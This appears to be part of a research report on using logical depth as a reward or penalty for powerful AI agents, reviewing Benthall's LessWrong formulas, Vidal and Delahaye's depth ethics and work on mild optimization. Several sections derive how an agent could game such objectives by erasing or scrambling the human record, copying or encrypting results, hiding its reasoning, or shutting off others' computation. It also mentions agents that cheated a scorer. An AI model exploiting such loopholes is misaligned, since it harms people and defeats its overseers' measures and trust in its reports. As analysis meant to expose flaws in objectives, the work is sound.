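An agent rewarded for logical depth might preserve humanity's records without preserving human life. If depth were penalised instead, an agent could reduce its penalty by destroying structure, copying old results or hiding new ones, without thinking any less. The published proposals all concern rewards, so the analysis of penalties is this report's own.

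### Benthall's first formula

Sebastian Benthall proposed a depth-based goal in 2014 in a post on the online forum LessWrong, *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*. He imagined a "supercontroller", a machine with unlimited power to optimise some function of what it perceives, and asked what that function should be. The disaster he wanted to prevent was the end of human history, with everyone dead and every memory of them gone. His formula was

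D(u/h)/D(u),

where u describes the universe, h describes humanity, and D(u/h) is the conditional depth of u with h as the baseline. The supercontroller would make this ratio as large as possible.

Benthall wanted the numerator to reward computation that uses humanity as an input, and the denominator to discourage all other computation. When a reader suggested that the machine might overwrite people with a program for solving logic puzzles, Benthall answered that this would raise D(u) and so lower the ratio.

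But D(u/h) measures the steps still needed to compute u when h is given. It is small if the future builds on humanity and about as large as D(u) if it does not, so the formula favours the futures Benthall feared. He realised during the discussion that he had "messed up the formula". His first repair, (D(h) + D(u/h))/D(u), has the same fault. He then suggested D(u) − D(u/h), which he called "like the opposite" of his original proposal.

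The first formula even gives the machine a reason to destroy h (derived here). It could encrypt a deep calculation, using random-looking parts of the human record as a one-time pad, then erase every copy of the record. The result would be shallow by itself but very deep relative to h, so the ratio would be enormous.

### The revised formula

In *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, Benthall argued for maximising

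g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h),

the number of steps that knowing h saves. His case compares two futures, Q and R, at moments when they are equally deep. In Q, the processes that make up human life continue for another couple of thousand years. In R, geometric crystals cover the Earth and use sunlight to make grey goo, which spreads through the galaxy. The quickest way to compute Q is to start from humanity and carry on, so knowing h saves many steps. R has overwritten everything human, so knowing h saves almost none.

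Benthall claimed only that g would keep humanity in existence, not that it would produce a good world. A reader of the first proposal had complained that the formula couldn't even rank a future where he stubbed his toe below one where he didn't. Benthall replied that people stub their toes all the time and humanity survives.

However, g has a ceiling (derived here) that undermines even this limited claim. In the first discussion, Benthall gave a rough rule that D(u/h) lies between D(u) − D(h) and D(u), so g can't be much more than D(h), the depth humanity had already reached when the machine started. A future that only keeps the information in h therefore gets nearly the maximum score.

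The table compares five futures in units where D(h) is 100. It leaves out copying time and assumes that depths are additive, as Benthall's informal argument did.

| Future | D(u) | D(u/h) | First formula | Revised formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human life continues | 150 | 50 | 0.33 | 100 |
| Machines erase all trace of humanity and compute something else | 150 | 150 | 1 | 0 |
| An archive of humanity survives, but no people | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
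| The same archive survives beside unrelated machines | 150 | 50 | 0.33 | 100 |
| People live on as parts of a computer | 150 | 50 | 0.33 | 100 |

The revised formula gives the worst score to machines that erase everything human, but it scores an archive the same as human life.

### Objections and replies

A reader of the first post described a scenario close to the archive, in which the machine scans everyone's brain, stores the scans on a hard drive in a secure facility, and kills the living. Benthall compared this with freezing the sick until a cure exists, and said it would still count as maintaining human existence. That defence works only if somebody eventually revives the people, and the machine has no reason to do so under g.

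A reader of the revised proposal suggested that the machine could put some humans in stasis pods and superheat the moon. Benthall answered that heating the moon would increase entropy, not depth. He thought the machine could do better by freezing humanity and growing "fractal grey goo", where he estimated D(u/h) at about D(u) − D(h). By that estimate, g is D(h) with or without the goo (derived here), so the machine has no reason to make the goo or to thaw anyone.

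Another objection was that people could live miserably as components of a computer that did deep work. Benthall called this the "Universal Chinese Turing Factory" and contrasted it with a "Montessori World", where everyone makes ever more elaborate art about the human condition. He argued that the factory's results would owe little of their depth to human involvement. The reader saw no reason for the two worlds to differ in depth, and Benthall began to doubt that his formula captured the distinction. The objection also holds against the revised formula (derived here). Both worlds retain humanity's past, so h saves the same number of steps in each. Because depth doesn't depend on who performs a computation, a supercontroller would not prefer people making art to people serving as components.

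The hashing objection was that the machine would repeatedly hash h and fill the universe with the output, which would be much easier to compute with h but would contain nothing of human interest. Benthall replied that it mattered whether the hashed value was algorithmically random, and he was right about the simplest case (derived here). An ordinary hash function reduces h to perhaps 256 bits. A program can store those bits and generate the rest of the output from them, so knowing h saves almost no computation and g is close to zero.

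The objection works if the scrambling is reversible and keeps all the information in h. A short program can then recover h quickly, so by the slow growth law the scrambled universe is nearly as deep as h. It is also shallow given h. The machine could therefore scramble the whole human record, leave nobody alive, and score close to the maximum.

Another objection was that our physics and our brains are inefficient computers, so the shortest computation of the future would bypass them. Benthall proposed using a physics simulator as the reference machine, and doubted that anyone could build a computer within our physics that was more efficient than the physics itself. But computers already predict some physical events much faster than they happen. An astronomer's computer can calculate the date of an eclipse centuries ahead in well under a second, and a machine that simulates physics could simulate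 that computer (derived here), so his reply doesn't rule out shortcuts.

### What belongs in h?

The remaining objections concern h, the description of humanity. One reader pointed out that the programmers would have to supply h before the machine started, and that knowing what to include would solve much of the problem of specifying human values. Another asked why the programmers shouldn't just order the machine to keep h in existence, since the proposal depended almost entirely on h.

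Benthall answered that h needn't isolate what is essentially human. It could contain everything that might matter, from DNA and brain structure to the whole historical record, and so would include the important parts. He also hoped that programmers could correct omissions later if the machine's abilities grew slowly. The reader doubted that the programmers would notice subtle mistakes without a better version to compare against.

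Including everything does guard against leaving something out, but g would protect each part of h only according to the computation needed to recreate it (derived here). *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) points out that some highly organised objects have low logical depth because their organisation lies in information that a program has to store. A person's memories may be partly like this, since many record accidents that no calculation could predict. A program can print such details quickly, so losing them would barely lower g, whereas losing 10,000 Bitcoin headers would lower it by about 4.9 × 10²⁷ hashes if no shortcut exists.

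### Depth as a moral value

Vidal and Delahaye, in *Universal Ethics*, also want agents to value logical depth, but for its own sake. They propose that people, robots and extraterrestrials should preserve deep objects, create more of them, and support whatever helps with either, such as libraries. They think the value of depth explains why we care about living things, works of art and scientific theories, which all result from long processes.

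They accept that a strict application might value a genius above an average person. Their response, that regarding everyone as having equal rights seems most compatible with democracy, relies on a value other than depth.

Duplicates also cause difficulties, because two identical books are together hardly deeper than one. A machine that maximised the depth of the whole world would gain almost nothing from a second copy. If it instead added up the depth of each book separately, it could keep raising its score by printing the same book (this second case is the report's own derivation). Vidal and Delahaye describe both ways of counting, along with three others based on the depth of the shallowest component, the depth of the deepest, and the product of all the components' depths, but they don't choose among the five.

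Their examples of deep objects include Bitcoin's public record of transactions. A computer that mines long chains of headers turns electricity into depth very reliably, so a machine rewarded for total depth would have no reason to compose a symphony instead unless the symphony added more steps for the same resources (derived here). A reader asked Benthall why a machine wouldn't replace a human brain with a puzzle solver, and that question applies here too.

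### What a penalty would encourage

Suppose instead that an operator wants a modest agent and penalises it for depth. Benthall, who considered minimisation briefly, thought that minimising D(u/h) might lead to "globe-flattening shallowness" and that a machine minimising depth would be "trying to stop time". The rest of this subsection is this report's own derivation, except where it names a source.

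Bennett's 1988 abstract, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* reproduces, lists a perfect crystal and a gas among the trivial objects. A crystal repeats one pattern, while the molecules of a gas are disordered. An agent penalised for depth would thus score better if it froze the world into a uniform block or vaporised it than if it left the world as it is.

The endgame table described earlier takes 10¹⁵ steps to calculate. Suppose the starting world has a depth of 10⁴⁰ steps and contains an older table of the same size for a different endgame, and the operator's automatic test accepts either one. The comparison table below leaves out the time needed to print the final state of the world and any work done by others.

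| What the agent does | Steps by the agent | Depth of the final world | Depth given the starting world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the new table | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴⁰ + 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Has a helper calculate it | A few billion | 10⁴⁰ + 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Copies the older table | 2 × 10¹² | 10⁴⁰ | Almost none |
| Calculates the new table, encrypts it and hides the pad outside the measured record | Slightly over 10¹⁵ | 10⁴⁰ | Almost none |
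| Calculates the new table and replaces everything else with random bits | More than 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |

If the operator penalises the depth of the final world, the agent's best option by far is to scramble everything else. A penalty large enough for 10¹⁵ steps to affect the agent's choice would give it 10²⁵ times as much reason to destroy the existing world, which has a depth of 10⁴⁰ steps. Doing nothing would be only negligibly better than calculating the table, since it would leave those 10⁴⁰ steps in place.

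An agent penalised for depth would have to find and destroy every copy of a book, because any remaining copy would preserve its depth. Hastily scrambling the contents might not be enough, because the result can look disordered and still be deep. Replacing the contents with fresh random bits would avoid that problem.

Penalising conditional depth removes the reward for destroying the existing world, and the agent gains nothing by delegating. But it doesn't discourage destruction. In the last column, the penalty for calculating the table is the same whether the agent leaves the rest of the world alone or replaces it with noise. Copying and encryption also incur almost no penalty. Copying may be what the operator wants if the older table is good enough, but here the copy passes only because the test is poor.

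A depth penalty can also create a worse incentive, which is to stop other people's computation. If the operator measures the whole world relative to its state that morning, the agent's penalty covers everything anyone computed during the day. In the earlier example, other computers performed 10²⁵ steps and the agent 10¹⁵. Switching off those computers would reduce the penalty by ten billion times as much as giving up its own task. Measuring only the agent's output would remove this incentive, but would miss anything the agent or its helpers had built elsewhere.

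An agent penalised for the depth of its output also has a reason not to explain itself. It could do all the calculations needed to check a bridge, then reduce its penalty by reporting only "the bridge is safe", which is shallow, and leaving out the proof or detailed log, which may be deep.

### Can a crude penalty protect itself?

Penalties on thinking itself also have loopholes, but *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* suggests why a poor one might still work. If the penalty makes an agent settle for a good enough plan, the agent is less likely to find a way to avoid the penalty.

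The model is the ticket machine from the first section, with plans in place of tickets and a penalty c for each plan evaluated. The agent can carry out only a plan it has evaluated. If c exceeds a half, which is the average value of a plan, the agent does better to evaluate none. The post's author thinks this kind of mildness might be stable, because an agent built to accept good enough plans might decide to rewrite itself as a maximiser, whereas this one already maximises expected utility.

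The post doesn't quantify the protection, but the model allows an estimate (derived here). Suppose one plan in a thousand is a loophole that looks better than any ordinary plan, and the agent doesn't know in advance that such plans exist.

| Cost of evaluating a plan | Value at which the agent stops | Chance that it chooses a loophole |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | About 0.5% |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | About 5% |
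| 0 | It never stops for an ordinary plan | Close to 100% if it keeps searching |

So a large penalty on computation helps, provided that enough ordinary plans are acceptable, a condition the post also states. An impossible task has no acceptable ordinary plans, and an agent given one may cheat. Sunehag reports that in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, most of the agents that set out to cheat the scorer had received an impossible task by mistake. An agent penalised for computation might have given up instead. The post on mild behaviour suggests that a large enough penalty could lead an agent to stop work, or even switch itself off, when further computation is no longer worthwhile.

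The post also warns that the protection may not last. The penalty is protected by the mildness it produces, so an agent that escapes it completely becomes a full maximiser at its next decision. If the chance of escape is the same at every decision, the agent will almost certainly escape eventually. At 0.5 per cent per decision, the chance is about 39 per cent after 100 decisions and more than 99 per cent after 1,000 (derived here). The post suggests that safety would require a very low chance of escape at each decision, a limited number of decisions, or some additional technique.

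Partial escapes could speed this up, because an agent that avoids some of the penalty searches a little harder and so is more likely to find another way to avoid it. The author expects that this could cause sudden, hard-to-predict changes in behaviour, for example when someone adjusts the strength of the penalty.

### The argument applied to depth

The self-protection argument fails for a penalty on depth, because the agent isn't penalised for searching if the search leaves no trace in the result (derived here). In the ticket model, c is zero. The agent can evaluate every plan it can think of, erase its notes, and be penalised only for the depth of the plan it carries out. After 5,000 plans, it has a more than 99 per cent chance of having found one of the loopholes.

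A long search doesn't necessarily make the chosen plan deep either. Suppose the agent picks the best of a million plans, each of which a program can generate quickly from its number. Specifying the number takes 20 bits. At a significance level of s = 100, a program can store the number instead of repeating the search, so the plan is shallow however long the agent spent comparing it with the others. The same applies to a choice among up to about 2¹⁰⁰ plans, far more than any agent could evaluate.

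A search does increase depth if its result contains many separate choices, like a long chain of Bitcoin headers. If a design has 1,000 independent parts and the agent picks each from a billion options, specifying the choices takes about 30,000 bits, which is too many to store as a hint at s = 3,000. A depth penalty would therefore discourage elaborate designs that require much calculation. It would not discourage a long search for one simple, extreme plan, which is the behaviour that mild optimization is meant to prevent.

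Ordinary limits on time and computing power would still give the agent some reason to stop thinking, but they would apply with or without the depth penalty. The post on mild behaviour notes that every agent whose thinking takes place in the physical world faces such limits.

### Optimization power

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky) defines an agent's optimization power using the share of possible outcomes that the agent would like at least as much as the one it achieved. The power in bits is log₂ of one divided by that share, so if the share is one in a million, the agent has exerted about 20 bits.

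Optimization power can be large when depth is small. A reader of Yudkowsky's post considered two goals for someone who has to output 10 million bits. The first is to make all the bits the same. Only two sequences do this, so success takes 9,999,999 bits of optimization power. The second is to produce an audio file of a pleasant song. Vastly more sequences would do, so success takes less optimization power, although the reader thought it much harder. Yudkowsky replied that identical bits seem easy only because we immediately see a short program for them. Someone who tried random sequences, and learned only whether each was right, would find identical bits harder to produce than the song.

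Logical depth measures how long a short program takes to produce an output. Ten million identical bits are shallow because a short program can print them quickly, while a song may be deeper if no short program can compose it without a long calculation (derived here).

Optimization power can also be small when depth is large. In another reader's example, an AI wants only to ensure that a certain coin does not land heads the next time someone flips it. About half the possible outcomes satisfy this goal, so the AI can exert at most about one bit of optimization power, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere (a structure that collects the Sun's energy) to keep checking that the coin is gone. If designing the sphere required 10³⁰ steps and no shortcut existed, conditional depth would be large (derived here).

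The two measures also treat repetition differently. One reader calculated that a device exerts three bits each time it solves a puzzle with eight equally likely states, or six bits for two puzzles. But the second solved puzzle adds almost nothing to the depth of the pair, because it is identical to the first (derived here).

Neither optimization power nor logical depth reliably measures effort. A reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can then achieve outcomes that Einstein couldn't, without any hard thinking. His optimization power is high, but the result of logging in has little logical depth. Both measures could have the same values if he had spent years guessing the password (derived here).

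To calculate optimization power, an examiner also has to know what the agent wanted. A sequence of thirty coin flips may look random and still be exactly what somebody was aiming for. Yudkowsky's test for attributing a goal is whether assuming one shortens the overall description of events, including the description of the goal. Calculating depth requires a baseline, a reference machine and a significance level, but not a goal.

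Both measures fail on the pink-car example from the first section (derived here). If the agent scores 1 for at least one pink car, a world with one pink car and a world where every car is pink score the same, so they have the same optimization power. Painting every car is also simple to describe because, given the starting world, a short program can change the colour of all the cars in a single pass. A penalty on either measure would therefore be almost the same for painting one car as for painting them all.
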